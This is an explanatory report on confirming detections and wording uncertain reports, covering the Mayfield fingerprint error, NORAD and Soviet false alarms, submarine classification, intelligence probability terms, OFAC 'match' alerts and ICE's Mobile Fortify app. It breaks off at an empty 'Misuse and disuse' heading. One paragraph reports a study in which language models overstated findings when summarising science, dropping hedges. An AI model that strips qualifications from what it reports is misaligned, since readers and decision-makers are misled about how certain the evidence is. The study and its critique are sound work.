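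A check also becomes less useful when its information is out of date. Suppose the second check in the launcher example relies on last week's photographs, and half of the parking places have changed occupants since. A launcher that arrived this week will usually fail the check, because the photograph almost certainly shows a different vehicle in that place. The check now passes about 47.5% of launchers instead of 90%, and still passes about 5% of other vehicles. Its likelihood ratio drops to 9.5, and fewer than half of the alerts that pass are correct. Outdated target information is one of the issues in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, discussed later.

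### The Mayfield fingerprint

A check can also fail because a search has picked out lookalikes, or because the checker already knows the first examiner's conclusion. Both were present in a fingerprint error that led the FBI to arrest an innocent man in 2004. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes the error in detail.

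On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a plastic bag of detonators. The bag had two usable fingerprints on it, and police sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. The fourth was a print of the left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose fingerprints police had taken when they arrested him as a teenager. Green did not yet know the name. He concluded that the prints matched and stopped comparing the other candidates.

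A second examiner, John Massey, already knew Green's conclusion when he verified the match, and the unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that linked him to the bombings. On 13 April it learned that Spanish examiners had compared the prints with a negative result. Two days later its laboratory was still "absolutely confident", although nobody there had found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed.

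On 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony a court might otherwise be unable to obtain. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, testified on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. That day, the FBI heard that Spanish police had matched it to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

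Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were unusually alike. Examiners compare "points", the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and Green had charted 15 that seemed to agree between the Madrid print and Mayfield's. Ten of them also corresponded to points on Daoud's finger, in much the same arrangement and with the same number of ridges between them. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger, but Green thought he saw them in blurred parts of the Madrid print after studying Mayfield's clear one.

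Green had also reinterpreted five of the seven features he marked before the search, each time bringing them closer to Mayfield's print. Four of the five original readings later proved correct. The Inspector General calls this reinterpretation circular reasoning. A feature that an examiner sees only because the suspect's print has one there would appear whether or not the suspect left the mark, so it does not change the likelihood ratio. Counting matching points does not solve this problem, since many experts thought 12 were sufficient and Green believed he had 15.

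Other details counted against the match. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's fingerprint at all, and Wieners said it gave him "heartburn from the get-go". The examiners explained it as a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides, so two separate touches would have had to line up by coincidence. Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither completed a comparison.

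### Why a search finds lookalikes

The examiners considered Mayfield only because his fingerprint resembled the one on the bag. Daoud was not in the database, so the search could return only other people. The software is designed to find the people whose prints are hardest to distinguish from his.

As with faces, a larger database contains more lookalikes. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare similar fingerprints are, but if, for illustration, one person in ten million had a finger similar enough to mislead an examiner, a database of 47 million people would contain about five. A man whom detectives already suspected for other reasons would almost certainly not be one of them, so a resemblance that would be strong evidence against him is much weaker evidence against someone found by searching the database.

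Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a professional board that investigated complaints, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, and that in all but one the candidate came from a computer search. His recollection doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't include how many correct identifications came from searches.

In April, suspects in the bombings blew themselves up during a raid on an apartment building outside Madrid, and Spanish police found documents with Daoud's name in the debris. They had his fingerprints on file from an immigration offence. His right middle finger matched the disputed print, including the upper left part, and his right thumb matched the other usable print on the bag, which the FBI had already established was not Mayfield's. The documents had nothing to do with fingerprint similarity, so they were independent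 evidence, unlike Massey's second look at the same two prints.

### Blind verification

In a blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. The Inspector General could not determine whether knowing Green's answer had influenced Massey, who declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. According to the review, Moses made the same mistake although he was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues.

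That argument has a gap, because Moses also knew the FBI's answer. He later said that eight matching points shifted his mind "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". We therefore can't tell how much of his error came from the similarity and how much from knowing the answer. Wieners said outright that his regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also said that in thousands of identifications since becoming a unit chief in 2001, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Either the first examiners were extremely careful or the verifiers were catching few of their mistakes.

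*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes how the FBI changed its procedures. Examiners must now record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at anyone's known prints. If they notice a feature later, they mark it on a separate photograph, so that a reviewer can tell which features they noticed only after seeing the known prints.

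Ordinary verifiers still know that a colleague has declared a match. But when a case rests on a single identified print, the laboratory adds a blind verification. A supervisor chooses an examiner from a different team and supplies unmarked photographs, without the search screens that would show how the candidate was found. Some of the photographs come from cases in which the first examiner excluded the suspect or reached no conclusion, so the blind verifier cannot assume that the prints match.

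Later research suggests that a second examiner who works this way is a good safeguard against false identifications. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, gave 156 examiners pairs of prints chosen through searches of the FBI's newer and larger database. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that each examiner was assigned 80 pairs from different people and 20 from the same finger, without being told the proportions. The examiners declared a match in 62.6% of same-finger comparisons and 0.2% of comparisons between different people, so a declared match has a likelihood ratio of roughly 300.

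No two examiners made the same false identification, although about 75 examiners, on average, judged each pair from different people. One examiner made most of the errors, so the 0.2% rate is a poor guide to any particular examiner's accuracy. The researchers found no sign that the larger database had raised the rate of false identifications. The FBI's matching software has also improved, and Knorr and Davis report in *Next Generation Identification system* that the bureau's examiners now compare fewer candidates per search.

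However, the study included only 151 pairs from different people, and a resemblance as close as Mayfield's may be much rarer than one in 151. A second examiner is also a weaker safeguard against missed matches than against false ones. Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners wrongly excluded the right person in 4.2% of same-finger comparisons, and that other examiners repeated 15% of those errors.

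### Missile warning from two kinds of sensor

In the 1970s the United States built independent confirmation into its system for detecting a nuclear attack. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe how satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor and ground radars then track the missile itself. Engineers call this dual phenomenology, because the two sensors respond to different physical effects. A heat source on the ground can look like a launch in satellite data, but radar will find no missile to track.

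Each kind of sensor produced its own false alarms. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a launch. To check such reports, duty officers at four command posts conferred by telephone and brought in more senior people if the threat seemed real. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threats to North America. In 1979 and 1980 only four incidents led to a conference at the next level, and none reached the last level, which would have included the President.

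Two of those four began with the computers and communications behind the sensors. On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed test data into the live warning system, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The screens showed a mass attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses such warnings, took three minutes to recognise and correct the error.

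At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but they still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's command post also received a warning.

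Two command posts received warnings of an attack, but the warnings did not confirm each other because both came over circuits from NORAD. Hart and Goldwater trace them to one faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

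The officers recognised the error within minutes because they had evidence that did not pass through the chip. The satellites and a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts, and those screens showed no missiles. The numbers in the false warnings also differed between posts and changed in ways that fitted no plausible attack. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned and the crews started their engines again.

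NORAD then removed the missile counts from the test message and installed a display of what it was sending to the others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he or she should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The chip cost 46 cents, and GAO told Congress in 1985 that repairs to it and to the test procedures and facilities had cost more than $16 million.

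Repeated detections from one sensor system can share the same error, as happened in a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. By his later account, he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack, because missiles from the United States would have taken several more minutes to come into their view. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket exhaust to the satellites. All five reports therefore came from the same error, and the later four were not independent evidence for the first.

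### BioWatch and what a positive result confirms

A check may confirm one claim without testing the more important one. In BioWatch, a US government programme begun in 2003, samplers in large cities drew air through filters to catch germs that an attacker might release. Technicians collected the filters, usually once a day, and laboratories tested them for DNA from a short list of dangerous organisms. If the first test was positive, the laboratory looked for other stretches of the organism's DNA before declaring a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

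The second test guarded against a laboratory error or a chance resemblance in one stretch of DNA, but it used material from the same filter, so it could not show how the DNA got there. A positive result meant that the laboratory had detected DNA associated with the organism, not that the organism was alive, that anyone had inhaled it or that someone had released it deliberately. Some of the bacteria on the list live naturally in soil and animals. In October 2003, filters in Houston picked up traces of one of these, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, although there had been no attack.

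To decide whether an attack had occurred, officials needed other evidence, such as positive filters downwind, new environmental samples, patients with matching symptoms or intelligence about a plot. Even the first result could take up to 36 hours from the release of the germs, and some treatments work best before symptoms appear. Officials who waited for sick people to confirm the attack would lose much of the benefit of detecting it early.

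### When to act before confirmation

The most obvious drawback of confirmation is that it takes time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 15 kilometres away in 50 seconds, so a 20-second check uses up two-fifths of the time available. Hart and Goldwater estimate that an intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile for less. Radar would confirm the intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellite's warning.

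Each check also discards some real threats. In the launcher example, the detector finds 95 of the 100 launchers, and the independent second check keeps 85 or 86 of them. The other nine or ten are among the roughly 960 alerts that the second check rejects, so a commander who treats every rejected alert as harmless will sometimes be wrong. A third independent check as good as the second would raise the share of correct alerts from 63% to 97%, but only 77 launchers would remain.

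Gathering more evidence can also expose the sensor. A drone that descends for a better photograph is easier to hear and shoot down. When a crew switches on a radar to confirm a contact, the signal reveals the radar's position. An enemy receiver can often pick up that signal from farther away than the radar can detect a target, because the signal has to travel only one way to reach the receiver but there and back to produce an echo.

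These costs can justify acting on weak evidence when delay is deadly and a mistake does little harm. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the harm done by acting on a false alarm and D the harm done by failing to act on a real threat. Acting is the better choice when p × D exceeds (1 − p) × F, which is when

p > F / (F + D)

If failing to act would be a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to justify acting, but the probability has to exceed 99% if the false alarm would be 99 times as harmful as failing to act. Nobody can put exact numbers on most such harms, but the formula explains why the same warning can justify starting a bomber's engines but fall far short of justifying a nuclear launch. The formula assumes that waiting would not help. If a check will finish in time, waiting for it may be better.

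Hart and Goldwater defend starting the bombers' engines in June 1980. They argue that bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape a submarine attack, that the crews could shut the engines down again, and that sending the bombers to attack would have required many further decisions by senior leaders. The senators conclude that the country was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO was more concerned in 1985, saying that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

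The incident gives some support to that unease, because precautions can be hard to stop once begun. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off in response to the 3 June alarm after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. An adversary who sees such movements may also take its own precautions, which the first side's sensors would then detect.

After the officers had recognised the data as false, there was confusion while they looked for its source. Senators Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

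## How reports word a detection

An officer who acts on a detection before it is confirmed needs to know that it is unconfirmed. Officers who never see the sensor data depend on the report's wording to know this.

### One output in five wordings

Suppose software on a drone compares a vehicle with reference pictures of an enemy launcher. The similarity score is 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90, so the software raises an alert. No second sensor has observed the vehicle, and nobody knows whose it is. The table shows how much of this a commander would learn from each of five possible reports.

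| Wording | Source | Category | Score | Error rate | Verification status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile identified" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Wrong: sounds complete |
| "Match" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Unclear: sounds complete |
| "Possible match" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Vague: some doubt, no reason for it |
| "93% similarity" | Missing | Missing | Given | Missing | Missing |
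| "Unconfirmed detection, one sensor" | Partial: how many sensors, not which | Missing | Missing | Missing | Given |

"Hostile identified" is the worst of the five because it adds claims that nobody has established. The software did not determine whose vehicle it was, and over the radio a pilot may take "hostile" as permission to fire. "93% similarity" reports the score accurately, but most people will read it as a 93% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. "Unconfirmed detection, one sensor" is the safest, though a commander could not tell from it whether the drone had found a launcher or a tent.

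None of the five includes an error rate. A complete report might read: "Drone camera, 14:20. Vehicle resembles a launcher, software score 0.93, threshold 0.90. In trials on these roads, 9 in 100 such alerts were launchers. No second sensor has checked it. Owner unknown." That takes about fifteen seconds to read aloud, too long for some radio calls, so navies, intelligence agencies and forensic laboratories have agreed on short terms with fixed meanings.

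### Possible, probable and certain submarines

Sonar operators hear many things that can be mistaken for submarines, including rocks, wrecks, whales and shoals of fish. NATO navies sort sonar contacts into four classes. A "certain submarine" is a contact that somebody has seen and positively identified as a submarine. A "probable submarine" is a contact for which there is strong cumulative evidence that it is a submarine. For a "possible submarine", the information points to a submarine but does not justify a higher class, and the operator adds whether confidence is low or high. A "non-submarine" is a contact whose characteristics rule a submarine out.

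These classes depend on the kind of evidence and have no percentages attached. An operator cannot reach "certain" by listening longer, because that class requires a sighting. A captain who hears "probable submarine" therefore knows that nobody has seen it.

The classes also don't show whose submarine it is, unlike the track identities used in air defence. *Identification of Friendly Submarines*, a page from COE CSW, a NATO-accredited naval centre in Germany, describes an underwater equivalent of IFF. The centre developed it because NATO had no such standard. Without one, a contact classed as a "certain submarine" could still be friendly.

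### The Swedish submarine hunts

"Strong cumulative evidence" is the weak point of the scale, because ten reports with the same unrecognised cause can be mistaken for ten independent pieces of evidence. This happened in Sweden, whose armed forces grade contacts in a similar way.

On 27 October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground in plain view near the Karlskrona naval base. A year later the Swedish navy used depth charges and mines to hunt for submarines in Hårsfjärden, a bay in the Stockholm archipelago, but none surfaced. A government commission concluded in 1983 that six foreign submarines, three of them midget submarines, had taken part in the intrusion and that they were Soviet. Sweden protested to Moscow.

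The hunts continued into the 1990s, and naval analysts came to rely on what they called the "typical sound", a crackling noise that underwater microphones picked up repeatedly. In 1996 the navy played recordings of it to two civilian scientists, Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg, who thought it might come from fish. Herring release gas from the swim bladder through an opening near the anus, and the bubbles sound like frying bacon. The scientists later recorded herring making the noise. A large shoal could produce it over a wide area, where a searching ship would find no submarine. In 1995 the armed forces acknowledged that other recordings attributed to submarines were of swimming mammals, probably mink.

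The analysts correctly recognised that the recordings resembled one another, but they were wrong to name the cause without having recorded the same sound from a known submarine.

The animals do not explain everything. A second commission reported in 1995 that foreign submarines had entered Swedish waters in the 1980s, including at Hårsfjärden, but that the evidence did not show which country had sent them. An inquiry by the diplomat Rolf Ekéus reached much the same conclusion in 2001. Both kept the classification "submarine" but withdrew the identification "Soviet". In 2008, however, Sweden's defence research agency attributed one of the main pieces of evidence for a submarine, a recording from October 1982, to a civilian passenger boat.

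After a search of the Stockholm archipelago in October 2014, Sweden's supreme commander announced that a small foreign submarine had certainly been there. In 2015 the armed forces reclassified one of the sightings as a workboat, though they still considered the intrusion proven. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported in 2019 that an important signal had come from a faulty Swedish weather buoy.

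Analysts can thus downgrade a contact's class years after the event. When a sound turns out to be herring, they cannot tell which contacts to downgrade if the records contain only "probable submarine". The records also need to identify the recording on which each class was based.

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts, by contrast, often have to judge things that nobody can go and look at. In 1951 a US estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that wrote it, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

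ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the present US standard in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive gives each term a probability range. Analysts who express a probability must use one of its two sets of terms and should avoid mixing them.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
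| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence describes how strong the basis for that judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

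The launcher detector from the earlier example shows how likelihood differs from confidence. About 9% of its alerts were right, so an analyst using the directive's terms would write, "This vehicle is very unlikely to be a launcher." If the army had tested the detector on thousands of vehicles on the same roads, the analyst could add, "We have high confidence in this judgement." If the detector were untested, the analyst might report the same likelihood with low confidence, and a commander would then have more reason to order a second look.

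The probability of an event and the analyst's confidence in that estimate are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst could plausibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and confidence low, because a probability near 100% needs strong evidence.

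ODNI also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. Applying the last rule to the Swedish recordings would have meant asking what else could make the typical sound. But the directive does not cover purely law-enforcement information, so a police report on a face match can fall outside it.

Fixed ranges help only if readers know them. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published an experiment in which 924 people read statements containing the directive's terms and gave the probabilities they thought the writer meant. With no guide to the terms, 32% of the answers on average agreed with the official ranges. When the range appeared in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", agreement rose to 66%. Neither a table that readers could open with a click nor a note that appeared when they moved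 the mouse over the term helped much. The directive has no instruction to print the range beside the term.

### Words for the strength of evidence

Forensic laboratories use words to express a different quantity, the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published the following example scale in 2015.

| Likelihood ratio | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | Supports neither proposition over the other |
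| 2–10 | Weak support |
| 10–100 | Moderate support |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong support |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support |

An alert from the launcher detector has a likelihood ratio of 95, which on this scale is "moderate support" for the proposition that the vehicle is a launcher. In the intelligence directive's terms, the same vehicle is "very unlikely" to be a launcher. Both statements are correct, because the forensic term describes only the strength of the alert as evidence, while the intelligence term also takes into account that launchers are rare.

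Courts face the same difficulty. In the 2025 study by Hicklin and colleagues, fingerprint examiners' matches had a likelihood ratio of roughly 300, or "moderately strong support". If the suspect was at first no more likely than any of 999 other people to have left the print, the odds after the match are 300 to 999, a probability of about 23%. The examiner's wording does little to prevent a juror from misreading "moderately strong support" as "probably him". Laboratories deliberately leave out the base rate because it depends on the other evidence in the case, which is for the court to weigh.

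Terms at the low end of the scale can even shift readers' beliefs in the wrong direction. Kristy Martire and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who read of "weak or limited" support for the prosecution often became less inclined to believe the defendant guilty, although a likelihood ratio of 5 should make them slightly more inclined to. The effect occurred only when weak evidence was described in words, which is a reason to give the number as well.

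### "Match" and "potential match"

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman told him that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". The first page of the credit report, supplied by the credit agency TransUnion, carried the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", according to the court opinion that TransUnion (2020) reproduced in its appeal to the Supreme Court. OFAC, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, keeps a list of people Americans may not do business with, including terrorists and drug traffickers.

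Read literally, the alert was only about two names, but the salesman restated it as a claim about Ramirez himself. The National Law Review notes that the dates of birth showed he was not the person on the list, so anyone with the full records could have seen the mistake. But TransUnion's software compared only first and last names. The Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) states that the company could have run more accurate searches and that another appeals court had warned it in 2010 that comparing only names broke credit reporting law.

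Ramirez also had trouble finding out what the dealer had read, because TransUnion left the alert out of the copy of the report it sent him. TransUnion told him in a separate letter that his name was a "potential match".

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. Hausfeld's *Ninth Circuit rules on Article III standing of absent class members* describes TransUnion's argument that he was not typical of the group, partly because his alert had called him a "match" instead of a "potential match". The Ninth Circuit let the group's case stand. TransUnion then argued before the Supreme Court that a "potential match" alert was at most misleading, not false. In 2021, the court's majority ruled that the harm from such a misleading statement was close enough to the harm from a false one for the people affected to sue.

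That ruling covered only the people whose alerts someone else had received, who numbered 1,853 according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. The other 6,332 could not sue for damages over the alerts because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential lender during the period the case covered.

"Potential match" is more careful, but without an error rate the dealer would have learned little from it. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate. If nearly all alerts are wrong, "potential" greatly understates the doubt. "Same first and last name; date of birth not compared" would have been more useful, because the dealer would have known what to check.

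### "Definitive"

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used since May 2025 to photograph people's faces or fingerprints and search government records. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* says the app returns "possible matches" with biographical information.

ICE officials reportedly used a much stronger word, calling an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described their position in an October 2025 statement quoted by Common Dreams. According to Thompson, they also said that an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was an alien.

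That word combines the claim that the face belongs to the person in the record with the claim that the record gives the person's present immigration status correctly. Even a perfect face match would not establish the second claim, because the person may have become a citizen since an official last updated the record. Ignoring the birth certificate removes the evidence most likely to expose an error in either claim, because the certificate did not come from the search.

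During an arrest in Oregon on 30 October 2025, an officer photographed a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A- and searched for her with ICE's facial recognition app. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony that the search produced only a "similar person" and that the officer was not sure whether it was her. A second search returned somebody else, so at least one result was wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that both names were incorrect. In February 2026 the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, wrote that nothing short of fingerprinting would provide certainty. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the app's results are not always definitive.

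Officers in the field may be more cautious than the reported position. The Daily Beast quotes an ICE officer who testified about another app, which suggests where people live. He said the app could show "100 percent" and still be wrong, and that officers had to do their own checks.

ICE has not explained the word in its public replies. Senators asked the agency about Mobile Fortify and set a deadline of 2 October 2025, which it missed, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey. Neither ICE nor DHS specifically answered the questions NPR (2025) sent in November about face-recognition apps. An ICE spokesperson said "Nothing new here" and that police forces had used such technology for years. In a later statement, quoted in NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), DHS called its methods constitutional. The reported position also conflicts with the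 department's rules as last made public. The privacy group EPIC (2025) quotes a DHS policy that forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement.

ICE was still expanding its use of biometric tools in the field in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*. The 2025 DHS inventory listed Mobile Fortify as deployed while testing, operator training and an appeals process were still in progress. In February 2026, the department's inspector general announced a review of how the department handles biometric data, but the announcement gave no completion date (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). A bill described in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* would restrict the app to ports of entry but would not specify what a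 match means.

### How a hedge gets lost

A report can lose its careful wording as people pass it on, even if no one lies. Suppose an analyst writes "possible launcher beside the barn, one image, not checked". A clerk enters it in a database, choosing "launcher" from a menu of object types and typing the rest in a remarks box. A week later, a planner searches for launchers and exports the type and position of each, without the remarks. The briefing map then shows a launcher symbol beside the barn, with nothing to indicate that the detection was uncertain and unchecked, and the briefer tells the commander it is a "known launcher site".

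If a second analyst then finds the entry in the database, they may mistake it for confirmation of the first analyst's report. The military map standard partly addresses this by giving "suspect" and "assumed friend" symbols a dashed outline that stays visible on the map. A database can similarly require a verification status for every object and block the export of any object without one.

The public version of the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq left out hedges that were in the secret version. In a key judgement about Iraq's weapons programmes, it shortened the opening "We judge that Iraq has continued" to "Iraq has continued". It also omitted an acknowledgement that the intelligence agencies had little specific information on Iraq's stock of chemical weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the analysts' judgements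 to the public.

A total count of matches can hide how uncertain they are, because it doesn't show how many a person has checked. *Fact-checking the Trump administration’s count of 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026) examines a figure that President Trump and his homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, publicised in July 2026. NPR's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026) describes federal officials trying to match names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers from Nevada's voter list, and reports that an official spoke of moving 40 more staff to manual review.

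Language models now do some of this retelling. ICE's AI platform, for example, gives staff access to such models, and the agency plans to add software agents that work with its data.

In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested whether language models keep qualifications when they summarise science. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models and checked whether each made a broader claim than the original. A typical change was from the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "was effective" in one group of patients became one that "is effective". Three of the models, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

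Developers have since replaced most of these models, and a medical abstract is unlike a sensor report, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would turn "possible launcher" into "launcher". An agency can measure that by giving its model a few hundred reports with known qualifications and counting how many of those qualifications the summaries keep. It can also reduce the risk by having ordinary software, rather than the model, copy the source, score and verification status into the summary.

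## Experiments on wording and operator trust

Adding the source, score and verification status to every report takes work, which is wasted if operators would act the same way without that information. Researchers have tested whether such information changes what people do by giving them an imperfect aid, varying what they knew about it and counting how often they followed it.

### Aids that show "friend" or "unknown"

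Engineers have built a version of IFF for infantry. A device on a soldier's rifle sends out a laser challenge, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device can show only "unknown", for the same reasons as with aircraft.

In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands published an experiment in which 24 people decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, sometimes with an aid that marked soldiers "unknown" if they did not reply to its signal. In some rounds 67% of the soldiers marked "unknown" were enemies, and in others 80%. The researchers told half of the participants these percentages and left the others to work them out. If friends and enemies are equally common, the figure is 67% when half of the friends fail to reply and 80% when a quarter do.

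Counting hits would not have shown how much people relied on the aid, because someone who shoots at everything hits every enemy. As Bryant explains, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well shooters tell enemies from friends from how readily they fire. The usual measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of enemies shot, F is the share of friends shot, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′, called sensitivity, means that the shooter is better at telling the two apart. A lower c, called response bias, means that the shooter fires on less evidence. Suppose one soldier shoots 80% of enemies and 20% of friends, and another shoots 93% and 42%. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, so they are equally good at telling the sides apart. But c is 0 for the first and −0.64 for the second, who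 is simply quicker to fire.

Someone who knows how reliable "unknown" is can work out how quick to be. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the best rule is to fire when the figure's appearance is more than

P(friend | "unknown") / P(enemy | "unknown")

times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. This ratio is 0.5 when 67% of unknowns are enemies and 0.25 when 80% are. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad, the ratios become 5 and 2.5. The shooter then needs to see real signs of an enemy, even though most unknowns are enemies.

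The participants who knew the percentages matched their readiness to fire to the aid's reliability better than those who did not. Bryant adds that people found the reliability hard to estimate from experience, and that their beliefs about it were not closely linked to how much they relied on the aid. People can therefore have a roughly correct belief about an aid's reliability and still rely on it too much or too little.

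In a study published in 2011, Heather Neyedli and colleagues compared a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell with one that showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared displays that combined reliability with the identification to ones that kept the two apart. According to Bryant, the dimming graphic made people more sensitive, and the combined display led to more appropriate reliance. The second result fits the experiment on the intelligence directive's terms, in which a probability range helped readers most when it was right beside the word.

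These displays were accurate because the experimenters had set the reliability themselves. In the field, somebody would have to measure it, and it would change whenever transponders failed or an ally without them joined the operation.

Warning people about a fault does not always help. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, ran two shooting experiments with 24 people each. In the first, people shot fewer friendly soldiers when they had either a rifle-mounted IFF device or a handheld display of friendly positions. In the second, the display sometimes ran ten seconds late. People then shot more friendly soldiers, and the increase was as large when they knew about the delay as when they didn't. This is likely because knowing that a map is ten seconds old doesn't tell people where the friendly soldiers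 have gone, whereas knowing how often an "unknown" reading is wrong lets them demand more evidence before firing.

Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after a short written briefing that either mentioned a general threat or did not. The threat briefing made them more likely to report figures as hostile. It did not significantly improve their detection of real enemies, and it slightly increased the number of friends and neutrals they mistook for enemies, though this last effect was marginal.

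Highlighting a target can affect how people identify it, even if the highlight doesn't say which side the target is on. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), soldiers used software that highlighted human targets without naming their side, but was more likely to highlight one side than the other. Soldiers were more ready to call a highlighted figure hostile when the software favoured hostile targets, though the shift was smaller than the odds justified.

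### Misuse and disuse

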